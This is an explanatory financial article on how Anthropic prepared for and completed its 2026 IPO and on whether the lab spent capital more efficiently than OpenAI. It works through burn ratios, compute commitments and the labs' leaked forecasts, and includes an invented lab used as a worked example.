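# Anthropic's first steps toward an IPO and its claim to be the capital-efficient AI lab

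## How a company goes public and how an AI lab spends its money

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that builds the Claude models. In December 2025 newspapers reported that it had taken its first steps toward an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the general public. Much of the coverage compared its spending with that of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Garfinkle (2025), in *How Anthropic grew*, noted that OpenAI had signed infrastructure deals worth more than $1 trillion. Anthropic was growing fast on far less and said it had found more efficient ways to train and run its models. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) described the IPO as the largest in history.

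Whether Anthropic was the thriftier of the two labs depends on what one counts. It also depends on when one asks, because a private company keeps its accounts private until an IPO requires it to disclose them in stages.

### From the first lawyer to the first trade

An IPO begins with outside lawyers reviewing the company's share register, contracts and corporate structure for anything that would delay a filing. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *IPO Guidebook* (2026) allows six to twelve months for this planning. A company that changes its mind at this stage can just stop, because it has no filing to withdraw. Nothing is officially disclosed during this period, so outsiders depend on leaks. The Financial Times used leaked information to report that Anthropic had hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, almost eleven months before the firm's name appeared on a public filing.

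The company then has to prepare its accounts. A private company can report to its investors in whatever form they accept, but for an IPO it needs audited statements that meet the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US body that oversees auditors. It normally needs three years of statements, though companies with less than $1.235 billion in annual revenue may file two. The finance staff must also learn to close the books faster each month and settle the definitions of the figures they plan to publish. This is especially important for an AI lab because several of the figures that labs like to quote have no standard definition. Outsiders can't see any of this work. It is useful even if the IPO never happens, because a buyer of the whole company would want the same audited statements.

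The company also chooses underwriters, the investment banks that manage the offering and sell the shares. Their appointment usually begins the pre-filing period, when the company may not yet offer shares to the public. Careless publicity, or "gun-jumping", can bring lawsuits and delay the offering, so Gibson Dunn advises clients to avoid the financial press and to say little about growth prospects. Executives' remarks therefore become less informative just as interest in the company rises. Large institutional investors are better placed, because the company may invite them to "test-the-waters" meetings, before or after filing, to find out whether they would buy. The public may not learn which banks are involved, because since March 2025 a company can leave their names out of its first draft filing, according to Hunton's *SEC Expands Nonpublic Review Process for All Companies Intending to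 Issue Securities*.

That draft goes to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. It is a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, and consists mostly of the prospectus, the document investors use to decide whether to buy. Under the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017), a company of any size may submit the draft confidentially. In an illustrative schedule from the law firm Gibson Dunn, SEC staff send comments after about four weeks, and the company revises the draft over another four to ten weeks. Anthropic announced its submission on 1 June 2026 without giving a share count or price, and said the step gave it "the option to go public". The submission did not commit it to doing so, and a company that drops its plans at this point may be able to keep the draft secret permanently, according to LexBlog. Anthropic spent 21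 weeks in confidential review, compared with 8 to 14 in Gibson Dunn's schedule.

The confidential stage ends when the company publicly files its S-1. It must do this, and release the earlier drafts, at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. The S-1 describes the business, its risks and how the company plans to use the money, and it includes audited accounts. The company attaches material contracts as exhibits, with some passages redacted. When a private AI lab files, outsiders can usually check its claims about costs against audited numbers for the first time. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, with the share count and price left blank.

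The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* explains that SEC staff check whether a company's disclosures follow the rules, not whether its shares are a good investment. The SEC waits at least 20 business days after the registration takes effect before posting the staff's comment letters online, so people who buy on the first day cannot use the letters to see where the staff had doubts.

A company can still back out after the public filing by applying to withdraw its registration statement. Under the rule set out in FindLaw's *Withdrawal of registration statement or amendment*, the application takes effect automatically unless the SEC objects within 15 days. The company forfeits its filing fee, and the withdrawn document stays in the public files. The disclosure hurts the company more than the lost fee, because competitors, customers and suppliers have by then read its accounts. Withdrawals are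 not rare. PolicyRisk's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2026), a summary of an SEC notice, puts them at about 548 a year across all kinds of registration statements, including those for IPOs.

Next is the roadshow, in which executives and bankers spend about a week presenting to possible investors. By then the prospectus includes a price range. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. Investors tell the banks how many shares they would take and at what price, and the banks record this in an order book. Once the SEC declares the registration effective, the banks recommend a price and the company sets it. Trading usually starts the next day. The company can withdraw the registration until it sells the first share, according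 to an SEC staff answer that PwC reproduces. After that, it can only remove the unsold shares from the registration.

The first trade sets a public price for the company, but only a small part of the shares is in circulation. Founders, employees and early investors have usually agreed to a lock-up that stops them from selling, typically for 180 days. Heavy demand for this limited supply can push the price well above what it will be once the other holders can sell. The underwriters may also buy shares to keep the price from falling far below the offer price.

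### Where the money goes

An AI lab has two large uses for computing power, training and inference. Training builds a model by processing data on thousands of chips for weeks or months while software adjusts the model's internal numbers. The lab pays for this, and for the experiments and failed runs that lead up to it, before the model has earned anything. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. Every question adds to the cost of inference, including questions from people who use a chatbot for free. An ordinary software company, by contrast, can serve another customer for almost nothing.

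Staff are the other big expense. Anthropic's headcount grew from around 500 in late 2023 to about 2,300 in December 2025, by Garfinkle's figures, and AI researchers are costly, though labs pay them partly in shares. Compute (the chips, data centres and electricity) costs more than payroll. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, identifies data centre capacity as Anthropic's largest expense. OpenAI's accounts for 2025, which the writer Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified, also suggest that compute is the larger cost. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, use them to calculate that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

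A lab can buy this capacity and pay at the start, or rent it from a partner and pay over the life of the contract. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, according to Tully, and when a lab rents, its partner buys them. Two labs with identical capacity can therefore report very different capital spending, though the one reporting less may eventually pay just as much.

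Even a lab that rents must decide how much capacity to order before it has the customers to use it, because building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the risk in remarks that Fortune (2026) reported in February. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year. Starting from about $10 billion, two more such years would bring it to $1 trillion, and a lab that trusted the trend would order compute to match. If revenue reached only $800 billion, Amodei said, "no hedge on Earth" could save the company from bankruptcy. A shortfall of a fifth is small for a business growing that fast. If the same growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion against a bill of $1 trillion.

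Ordering too little compute is also risky, because a lab short of chips has to ration its customers or train smaller models, and the customers can go elsewhere. In a January 2026 post quoted by The American Bazaar, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that access to compute "defines who can scale" and that securing it "requires commitments made years in advance". The two companies agreed on how buying compute works but differed over how much to commit to.

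### Five figures and three ratios

*Run-rate revenue* is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, for instance one month's sales times twelve. In a growing company it exceeds the revenue of the year just ended, sometimes by a lot. Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending* reported a run-rate figure of $20 billion for OpenAI in 2025, while the company's audited accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion for the year. Both numbers are correct, but comparing one company's run rate with another's recorded revenue is misleading.

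*Operating profit* is revenue minus the costs of running the business, and a negative result is an operating loss. *Net loss* also includes interest, tax and changes in the book value of financial instruments, such as notes that investors can convert into shares. OpenAI's operating loss for 2025 was $20.92 billion and its net loss was $60.4 billion, so almost $40 billion of the net loss came from outside its operations.

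*Cash burn* is the cash a company uses in a period beyond what its business takes in. It can move quite differently from either kind of loss. Paying staff in shares increases the operating loss but uses no cash. When a customer pays a year ahead, the company receives the cash before it records the revenue. When the company buys chips, it spends the cash at once but records the cost over several years.

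A *compute commitment* is a contract or announced plan to buy capacity in future years. Most of it is not counted in the figures above until the capacity comes into use. Some commitments are firmer than others. According to The American Bazaar, the chipmaker Nvidia told investors in November 2025 that there was "no assurance" its widely publicised agreement with OpenAI would become a contract. Under other deals, the lab must pay even if it leaves the machines idle.

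From these figures one can build at least three measures of thrift:

Burn ratio = cash burn ÷ revenue for the same period

Capital raised per dollar of revenue = all capital raised to date ÷ annual revenue

Commitment multiple = total compute commitments ÷ annual revenue (or run-rate revenue, if so labelled)

Larch, an invented AI lab, recorded $4 billion in revenue last year and burned $1 billion in cash. Its December sales were $500 million, which gives a run rate of $6 billion. It has raised $12 billion, of which $9 billion is still in the bank, and has signed binding contracts for $120 billion of compute over the next six years.

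Larch's burn ratio is 1 ÷ 4, or 25%, meaning it spends 25 cents more than it takes in for each dollar of sales. This looks careful for a young company that is growing quickly. Its capital raised per dollar of revenue is 12 ÷ 4, or $3, which is middling but somewhat unfair to Larch, because three quarters of the money is unspent. The same distortion affects real companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the capital Anthropic had raised at $141 billion and the cash it still held at $131 billion, so a ratio based on capital raised treats mostly unspent money as spent.

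Larch's commitment multiple is 120 ÷ 4, or 30. Using run-rate revenue lowers it to 20, but only the measure of revenue has changed. Either way, Larch has promised its suppliers decades' worth of current sales. Spread evenly, the contracts cost $20 billion a year, so revenue must grow fivefold to cover them, before Larch pays any employees. Suppose the first $20 billion falls due when revenue has reached only $10 billion. Compute alone then costs $10 billion more than the company takes in, and the burn ratio jumps from 25% to at least 100% without any new decision by Larch.

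Because the burn ratio covers the past year, a lab early in its contracts can have a good ratio even when its commitment multiple, which reflects a bet on future years, is alarming. Anyone praising the lab's efficiency should say which measure they mean.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in January 2026

Anthropic sold mainly to businesses, including many software developers, and was ending 2025 with run-rate revenue of nearly $10 billion. Amazon and Google were its best-known corporate backers, and its last completed funding round, in September 2025, had valued it at $183 billion. OpenAI was larger and far more dependent on consumers. Its money came from ChatGPT subscriptions and from developers who paid to build on its models, and it was turning to advertising to make money from the many people who used ChatGPT for free. Good Morning America's *SpaceX, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the app had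 900 million weekly users by March. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest outside shareholder, and SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, was another major backer. A sale of employees' shares in October 2025 had valued OpenAI at $500 billion.

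## The first reports of IPO preparations, December 2025 and January 2026

On 2 December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini to begin work on an IPO, which could come as soon as 2026. OODA Loop's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races OpenAI to go public* reproduces the opening of the story. Two people who knew of the decision said Anthropic had picked the firm in the previous few days. Others said it had also held preliminary, informal talks about an IPO with big investment banks. The newspaper inferred from this that Anthropic was not close to choosing underwriters.

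The newspaper did not name its sources. One thought a listing in 2026 was possible, and another warned that this was probably too optimistic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic prepares for a potential IPO race with OpenAI*.

Anthropic hired a law firm it already used. Wilson Sonsini had advised the company since 2022, including on the commercial side of Amazon's investments, so it already knew some of the contracts that an IPO lawyer has to review. The firm had also worked on the IPOs of Google, LinkedIn and Lyft (Nusca, 2025, *Anthropic plows toward an IPO*). OpenAI later chose two firms, Cooley and Wachtell Lipton Rosen & Katz, for its own IPO preparations (Pau and Muppidi, *OpenAI Selects Law Firms Cooley, Wachtell for IPO Prep*).

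One anonymous source told the Financial Times that Anthropic was working through an internal checklist of changes it would need to make before an IPO. Coverage also pointed to Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, who joined in 2024 after six years at Airbnb, where he had played a key part in the company's listing. Rao's arrival is weak evidence of a plan, because a company raising billions from private investors needs an experienced finance chief anyway. The checklist is better evidence, though it was reported by only one source. Anthropic was also negotiating a private funding round at a valuation above $300 billion, so it had another way to raise money if it decided against an IPO.

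In its response, Anthropic did not dispute the hiring or the bank talks. A spokesperson called it "fairly standard practice" for companies of Anthropic's size to operate as if they were already public, and said the company had not decided when or even whether to list. The Star's *Anthropic plans an IPO as early as 2026, FT reports* (2025), a Reuters story, includes the statement. Anthropic later gave Reuters much the same answer directly, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic explores IPO plans as it contends OpenAI*.

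Other outlets went further than the company's statement or the Financial Times report. Edwards (2025), in *Anthropic considers IPO despite warnings that excess liquidity is blowing a bubble*, wrote that the company had denied making any such plans, which the spokesperson had not done. Edwards's own source, someone familiar with Anthropic, said only that it had made no definitive decision. Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic hires legal heavyweights for a potential 2026 IPO*, wrote that Anthropic had "formally" engaged the lawyers to "orchestrate" an offering, while the Financial Times reported that they had begun work on one. The newspaper's account and the company's statement are compatible, because a company can hire IPO lawyers and sound out banks while it is still undecided and can drop the idea at little expense.

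### The New York Times article

In January 2026 Erin Griffith and Lauren Hirsch of The New York Times reported, from their own sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for IPOs but that both were "very early in the process". The Financial Times was therefore no longer the only source for the news.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, was further along. Its executives had told investors that they planned an IPO within 12 months barring a major market shock, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SpaceX, OpenAI, and Anthropic Poised for Record-Breaking IPOs This Year*. According to *2026 Is Poised to Be the Year of the Tech IPO*, Musk had publicly endorsed a report about the preparations, while Anthropic's chief communications officer said there were no immediate plans. SpaceX was soon lining up four Wall Street banks, according to The Week's press round-up, *Will SpaceX, OpenAI and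 Anthropic make 2026 the year of mega tech*. Anthropic's discussions with banks about leading roles were still early on 27 March, according to Bloomberg's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026), so Griffith and Hirsch seem to have judged the stage correctly.

Their article also reported that Anthropic had raised at least $40 billion and OpenAI over $60 billion. It put Anthropic's run-rate revenue at $8 billion to $10 billion and OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13 billion. These revenue figures are not directly comparable, because one is an annualised rate and the other is a full-year figure. The Week put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $20 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO might just be juicier than OpenAI's* cited a Financial Times estimate, made before the year had ended, of $4.2 billion for Anthropic's 2025 sales.

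| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Capital raised | at least $40 billion | over $60 billion |
| Run-rate revenue | $8–10 billion | over $20 billion |
| Capital raised per dollar of run-rate revenue | $4 to $5 | about $3 |
| Revenue for 2025 | about $4.2 billion | $13 billion |
| Capital raised per dollar of 2025 revenue | about $9.50 | about $4.60 |

By this measure Anthropic was the less efficient lab, on both run-rate revenue and revenue for the year. The measure disadvantages a young company that has just raised a lot of money, and Anthropic's total may include money it had not yet received. Asianet Newsable put the total at only $27.3 billion in early December. The difference is close to the $15 billion that Microsoft and Nvidia had said in November they might invest. With the lower total, the two labs are about equal on run-rate revenue, though Anthropic still trails on revenue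 for the year. Using either total, the comparison does not support the idea that Anthropic had operated on unusually little capital for its size.

Griffith and Hirsch's article described both companies as spending heavily and did not present Anthropic as the more efficient one. It reported that OpenAI planned to spend $115 billion from 2025 to 2029, which could lead readers to think OpenAI was the bigger spender. But we can infer little about efficiency from a large total without knowing what the money buys.

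The Economist's *SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic fuel mega IPO ambitions*, published in December, used the same $115 billion figure for the cash OpenAI expected to burn before becoming profitable in 2030. Total spending would be much higher, because revenue covers some of the costs. The Economist's reading fits the accounts better. OpenAI's costs were $34 billion in 2025, and five years at that rate would come to $170 billion, even without growth.

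### Two investors, and the missing accounts

Griffith and Hirsch quoted Paul Wick, a technology fund manager who doubted the labs' business models, and Jeff Richards, a venture capitalist who said outsiders could not see the companies' numbers. Richards was right, though he had a motive to fend off sceptics, since his firm had invested in Anthropic and stood to gain from a successful IPO.

Even informed outsiders could be far off in estimating an AI lab's losses. In December The Economist expected OpenAI to report a net loss of around $12 billion for 2025, on revenue of a similar size. The revenue estimate was good, but the audited net loss was five times the forecast, and even the operating loss, at about $21 billion, was far above it.

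If, as Richards argued, outsiders could not see enough of the labs' economics to condemn them, they also had too little information to establish that Anthropic was the thriftier of the two. Katie Prescott of The Times, quoted in The Week, noted that staying private would let the labs keep "a comfortable cloak of secrecy over their operations".

Wick had reason for doubt even before seeing the accounts, because it was already known that both labs were losing money, faced strong competitors and expected to need far more computing power. The Economist cited the precedent of Uber, which was unprofitable when it listed in 2019. Its shares took four years to rise reliably above the IPO price, and did so only once the company had positive cash flow. An investor would have done better in an S&P 500 index fund.

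### Where the contrast over spending came from

The opening of the Financial Times story had also grouped Anthropic with OpenAI among the "massive, lossmaking research labs at the heart of the AI boom", rather than contrasting the two. Hajdari's *Anthropic considers IPO preparations as AI rivalry intensifies* likewise described businesses whose growth depended on extraordinary amounts of capital and computing power.

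Within a day, on 3 December, Asianet Newsable ran the same comparison in an article from the investor site Stocktwits, which judged that Anthropic's "report card looks slightly better" for public investors. The article contrasted OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of planned computing investment with Anthropic's wider reach among business customers. It also compared leaked forecasts, in which Anthropic expected a profit in 2028 and OpenAI expected a large operating loss that year.

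Also on 3 December, Edwards reported that analysts at Deutsche Bank thought Anthropic had an easier route to profit than OpenAI. Edwards quoted payments data showing that the value of OpenAI's subscriptions had grown 18% during 2025, and that in the major European markets it had been almost flat since June. The value of Claude subscriptions had grown nearly sevenfold from a much smaller base. These figures suggest that Anthropic was finding customers quickly, which matters for profit, but they exclude costs, and a company can sell more subscriptions while losing money on each one. They also leave out much of Anthropic's business, which came mainly from companies.

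The Economist reported that Anthropic might break even a couple of years before OpenAI but would "still bleed billions beforehand" and, like OpenAI, would have to spend heavily on data centres to keep up.

Anthropic itself made a separate argument about efficiency in the engineering sense, meaning more capability from each chip. Garfinkle had already reported a version of it when Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, made the case in a CNBC interview with the phrase "do more with less". Chang and Hsiao's *Anthropic champions efficiency over scale in AI infrastructure race* then brought the argument to the trade press, describing Anthropic as putting better algorithms and high-quality data ahead of adding computing capacity. The article attributed the claim to Anthropic and did not test it.

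By the end of January the contrast had become a routine part of IPO coverage. Nolan (2026), in *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance*, suggested that Anthropic might be more attractive to investors because it was expected to break even in 2028, against 2030 for OpenAI. In February Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's "relentless infrastructure spending" with Anthropic's emphasis on "restraint", which referred to safety guardrails and keeping advertising out of Claude, not to spending.

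The impression that Anthropic was more capital-efficient than OpenAI therefore combined three claims. No one disputed that OpenAI planned to invest more. Anthropic also forecast that it would break even sooner, and its executives said it used computing power more economically. The last two claims came from a company that was courting investors, and outsiders could not yet check them against audited accounts.

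### Why the labs wanted public money

Neither lab had struggled to find private backers. According to The Economist, Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI had together raised nearly $120 billion. Anthropic was also young for a listing, since it would turn five in January 2026 and the typical American company now goes public at 16.

The labs needed more money than private investors could easily supply. The total held by private investment funds worldwide had grown by about 10% a year from 2012 to 2021, but had since levelled off at just over $20 trillion. The pension funds and other institutions that supply this money wanted some of it back before they put in more. The labs' funding rounds were also becoming too large for the small number of investors who took part. OpenAI's latest had raised $40 billion, more than any IPO until then. A fund that contributes a meaningful share of such a round takes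 a large risk on one company. Public stock markets, worth around $130 trillion in total, can spread that risk among far more people.

Private investors also want a way to cash out. Edwards noted that companies of Anthropic's size find it hard to keep asking venture capitalists for billions with no "exit" in sight. A listing lets existing backers sell their shares, at least after any lock-up ends, and that prospect makes the next private round easier to justify while the IPO is still in preparation. A listed company can also use its shares to pay for acquisitions, according to the Reuters report in The Star. Employees are less likely to leave when they expect to be able to sell their shares soon.

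OpenAI's need for capital was more obvious than Anthropic's. According to Nolan, it had reportedly committed to $1.4 trillion of data centre spending by 2033 and had raised about $64 billion. HSBC projected that OpenAI would be $207 billion short by 2030 even if its revenue reached $213 billion. It was already seeking another $100 billion privately, and Nolan expected any IPO to come on top of that round. Anthropic was also preparing for an IPO while negotiating a large private round. Its claimed efficiency may have reduced its need for outside money, but that need was still very large.

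Listing would expose the labs to more scrutiny. The Economist called public investors "far more discerning" than private ones. It thought the labs might run out of capital if they stayed private, but that if they listed, the market might lose patience before they made a profit. Listed companies also report results every quarter, which Nolan thought could be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated mission of developing safe and beneficial AI. Anthropic, which also presents itself as safety-focused, would face the same difficulty. Listing would also make recruitment harder. Employees who join before an IPO can receive shares that may jump in value at the listing, while those who join afterwards get options that pay off only if the share price keeps rising.

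### The race with OpenAI

The Financial Times's sources were already saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were in effect competing to list first, and that investors were keen for Anthropic to win. Those investors had their own reason to want an early listing, since it would let them sell their shares sooner.

OpenAI had been playing down its IPO plans. In November 2025 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was not planning an IPO in the near term, although Reuters had reported that it might file in the second half of 2026. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said on a podcast in December that he was not excited about running a public company.

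On 29 January 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was preparing for a listing in the fourth quarter. The article's opening, reproduced in OODA Loop's *OpenAI Plans Fourth-Quarter IPO in Race to Beat Anthropic to Market*, cited people familiar with the matter, who described informal talks with banks and said that OpenAI was speeding up its plans as competition with Anthropic grew. OpenAI executives had privately expressed concern that Anthropic would list first. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Preps Fourth-Quarter IPO and Builds Out Finance Team* gives the date of the Journal's report.

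OpenAI executives had some reason to worry that Anthropic would go public first. Anthropic had told financial partners that it was open to an IPO by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI planning IPO for late 2026, fears Anthropic might go public first*. That was much more specific than its public position in December, when it would not say whether it wanted to list at all. Both companies were also hiring for the finance jobs that a listing creates. OpenAI had recruited a chief accounting officer, Ajmere Dale, and had put Cynthia Gaylor in charge of investor relations. Anthropic's recruits included Andrew Zloto and Kevin Chang, a former investor at the private equity firm Blackstone. These hires are firmer evidence than the reported worries of unnamed executives, but they show only that both labs were preparing for a listing, because a company would need the same people even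 if it had no rival.

Nolan plausibly reasoned that the first big AI lab to list could capture most of the pent-up demand, especially from individual investors. Investors who wanted to bet on AI in the stock market mostly had to buy Nvidia, smaller firms that rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, or giants like Microsoft and Alphabet, which had several other businesses. Asianet Newsable added that if both labs went public together at high prices, some investors might have to choose one. If so, OpenAI had an extra reason to hurry, because a direct comparison might favour Anthropic, which expected to break even two years earlier.

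The advantage of going public first was uncertain, because the second company could learn from the first one's disclosures. Anthropic submitted its confidential draft on 1 June, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic files to go public, setting stage for huge IPO* (2026) reported, and OpenAI filed about a week later. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook then said in Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) that the timing of the regulator's reviews could affect what each company disclosed. If Anthropic published extensive information first, it would draw most of the public and regulatory attention, and OpenAI could adjust its own disclosures in response.

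## The leaked forecasts that put Anthropic's spending below OpenAI's

In December and January, journalists quoted break-even dates from forecasts that the two labs had given investors in the summer of 2025. Berber Jin's *Anthropic Is on Track to Turn a Profit Much Faster Than OpenAI* (2025) described these forecasts in The Wall Street Journal about three weeks before the first report of Anthropic's IPO preparations. Anthropic expected to break even for the first time in 2028. OpenAI expected an operating loss of about $74 billion that year, roughly three quarters of its revenue, and no profit until 2030. By then OpenAI would have burned about 14 times as much cash as Anthropic.

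The 14-fold gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's expected cash burn partly reflects the different periods the two totals cover. Smith (2025), in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*, put OpenAI's burn at $115 billion through 2029. A fourteenth of that, about $8 billion, would be Anthropic's total, but Anthropic expected to stop burning cash after 2027, two years before OpenAI. The yearly forecasts for OpenAI in The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* add up to $61 billion for 2025 to 2027, between seven and eight times Anthropic's total. OpenAI's revenue was also about three times Anthropic's. If that ratio held, OpenAI would burn around two and a half times as much per dollar of sales.

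The $74 billion is an operating loss, not cash burn. The Decoder's table lists OpenAI's forecast cash burn for 2028 as $47 billion. Stock compensation probably accounts for part of the difference, and the Journal reported that OpenAI was giving out more of it than Anthropic. Smith mistakenly described OpenAI's $9 billion cash burn for 2025 as its net loss.

### The burn ratios, year by year

Anthropic and OpenAI both expected to burn cash equal to roughly 70% of their sales in 2025. Anthropic forecast a burn of almost $3 billion on $4.2 billion of sales, and OpenAI forecast $9 billion on $13 billion. Their forecast ratios diverged only in later years.

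| Year | Anthropic, burn ratio | OpenAI, burn ratio | OpenAI, burn ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 70% | about 70% | $9 billion ÷ $13 billion |
| 2026 | about 33% | 57% | $17 billion ÷ $30 billion |
| 2027 | 9% | 57% | $35 billion ÷ $60 billion |

The percentages come from the Journal and the dollar amounts from The Decoder's table. The two sets of figures agree to within a percentage point, which suggests that both outlets used the same forecast. The Journal did not publish the dollar figures behind Anthropic's ratios for 2026 and 2027.

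Anthropic's ratio could fall that fast only if its spending grew much more slowly than its sales. The company spent about $1.70 for every dollar of revenue in 2025 and was forecast to spend $1.33 in 2026. If sales doubled, spending could rise by a little under 60%. Because OpenAI's ratio was flat, its spending could grow as fast as its revenue, and with revenue doubling from 2026 to 2027, its cash burn would double too.

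When the Journal published these numbers, 2025 was the only year in the table that was mostly over, and the two labs were level that year. Anthropic's advantage, which much of the IPO coverage described, was projected for 2026 and 2027. OpenAI then finished 2025 slightly better than it had forecast. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that the company burned $8 billion, or 61% of its $13.1 billion in revenue.

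Anthropic compares better with OpenAI on losses than on cash. In mid-December, Anthropic expected to lose about $5.2 billion for the year on revenue of $4.5 billion, or about $1.16 per dollar of revenue, according to reporting by The Information quoted in Parekh's *Diving into OpenAI vs Anthropic financial growth metrics*. OpenAI had projected a loss of $21.2 billion, or about $1.63 per dollar of revenue. The comparison somewhat favors Anthropic because only OpenAI's figure includes depreciation (the yearly cost of equipment already bought). Anthropic's figure also came from its most optimistic projection.

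The labs also count revenue differently, which affects every ratio that includes it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude to their cloud customers, and Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the partner's cut as a marketing expense. When Microsoft resells OpenAI's models, OpenAI records only the 20% it receives. Both methods are allowed. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios for *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that switching to OpenAI's method would cut Anthropic's revenue by 6% to 10%. If the same held in 2025, Anthropic's burn ratio for that year would rise from about 71% to between 76% and 79%, because it would have burned the same cash on less revenue. That ratio would be worse than OpenAI's. The forecast for 2027 would rise only from 9% to about 10%.

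### Why the forecasts diverged

Companies supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. They mostly pay for what they use, so Anthropic's revenue rises with its computing costs. By contrast, Muppidi (2026), in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Are Missing Their Own Margin Forecasts*, reported that only about 5% of ChatGPT's 910 million weekly users were paying customers. OpenAI spent $3.9 billion in 2025 on inference for the rest, which was nearly half of its total inference costs and equal to nearly half of the cash it burned that year.

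Anthropic had few free users to support. Its expected gross margin for 2025, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was 40%. Including the cost of free users would have lowered it to about 38%, according to an estimate from The Information that Parekh quotes. On revenue of $4.5 billion, the difference is about $90 million.

Excluding free users, however, OpenAI spent less than Anthropic on running models for each dollar it earned. Its paying users cost $4.5 billion to serve, or about 34 cents per dollar of the company's revenue. Anthropic expected inference costs of $2.7 billion, or 60 cents per dollar. Some of this difference may reflect how the labs charge, because monthly subscriptions also bring in money from people who rarely log in. Still, the figures don't show that Anthropic had found a cheaper way to serve customers, only that it had a larger share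 of paying users.

Relying on business customers also carried a risk that a burn ratio does not measure. According to Parekh's quotations, Anthropic had told investors that at least nine customers were each spending more than $100 million a year, and Microsoft was on track to spend $500 million. Losing a customer as large as Microsoft would remove more than a tenth of 2025 revenue.

Anthropic was also staying out of image and video generation, which needs much more computing power than text. OpenAI had launched a video app, Sora, which Smith thought might be costing it millions of dollars a day. Muppidi listed Sora as a likely reason for OpenAI's shrinking margins, along with the rush of people making images in the style of Studio Ghibli films. By April 2026 OpenAI had shut Sora down to concentrate on business customers and coding, so this part of the spending gap was already narrowing.

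Research was a bigger reason for the spending gap, because OpenAI was reserving far more computing capacity for it than Anthropic was. OpenAI was also spending almost $100 billion on backup data-centre capacity in case demand exceeded its plans. Sam Altman considered a shortage of computing power a bigger danger than a surplus.

In 2025 Anthropic expected to spend more on training relative to its revenue than OpenAI did. It forecast $4.1 billion in training costs, about 91 cents for each dollar of revenue, while OpenAI forecast $9.4 billion, about 72 cents per dollar. Anthropic expected its ratio to fall below OpenAI's in later years because its sales would grow faster than its training costs, not because it planned to train less.

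### Revenue per dollar of computing

The Information had seen projections from the same period and directly compared the labs' computing costs in *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency*. OpenAI projected that it would spend about $235 billion on training and running its models from 2025 through 2028. Anthropic planned to spend less than a third of that in its optimistic forecast, although both companies projected similar revenue growth.

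Anthropic's optimistic forecasts also put its computing spending below OpenAI's relative to revenue. OpenAI forecast about $203 billion of sales over the four years and planned to spend $235 billion on computing, or around $1.16 per dollar of sales. Anthropic would spend at most a third as much on computing, about $78 billion. The Information's *Anthropic Projects $70 Billion in Revenue* put its optimistic sales forecasts at close to $5 billion for 2025 and as much as $70 billion for 2028. A later 20% increase in the 2026 forecast implies that the original was about $15 billion. Those three years total $90 billion, so even with no sales in 2027, Anthropic would spend less than 87 cents on computing per dollar of revenue.

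"Server efficiency" in this sense is a financial ratio that improves when a lab gets more work out of each chip, which is what Anthropic's executives meant by doing more with less. It also improves when the lab raises its prices, finds customers who use the service during quiet hours, or sells more than it expected. Readers cannot separate these causes using The Information's projections. The projections also depend heavily on the $70 billion in revenue, most of which Anthropic would have to earn from customers it did not yet have, using capacity it would need to reserve in advance.

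### How the forecasts aged

Both sets of documents predated OpenAI's largest computing contracts, which brought its commitments to as much as $1.4 trillion. The Journal noted this and expected OpenAI's spending to rise. By early 2026, according to The Decoder, OpenAI had raised its forecast cash burn from $17 billion to $25 billion for 2026, from $35 billion to $57 billion for 2027, and from $47 billion to $85 billion for 2028. Its revenue forecasts for 2026 and 2027 hardly changed, so its expected burn rose from the 57% of revenue that the Journal had reported for both years to about 83% for 2026 and 92% for 2027.

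Anthropic's forecast was also old, and it was one of several. The Journal used the company's base case, the one it considered most likely, while The Information usually reported the most optimistic case. In February 2025, for example, Anthropic's base case for 2027 revenue was $12 billion and its best case was $34.5 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027* (2025). Because they used different cases, the two outlets gave different dates in November 2025. The Information reported that Anthropic could generate cash as soon as 2027, and a few days later the Journal reported that it expected to break even in 2028.

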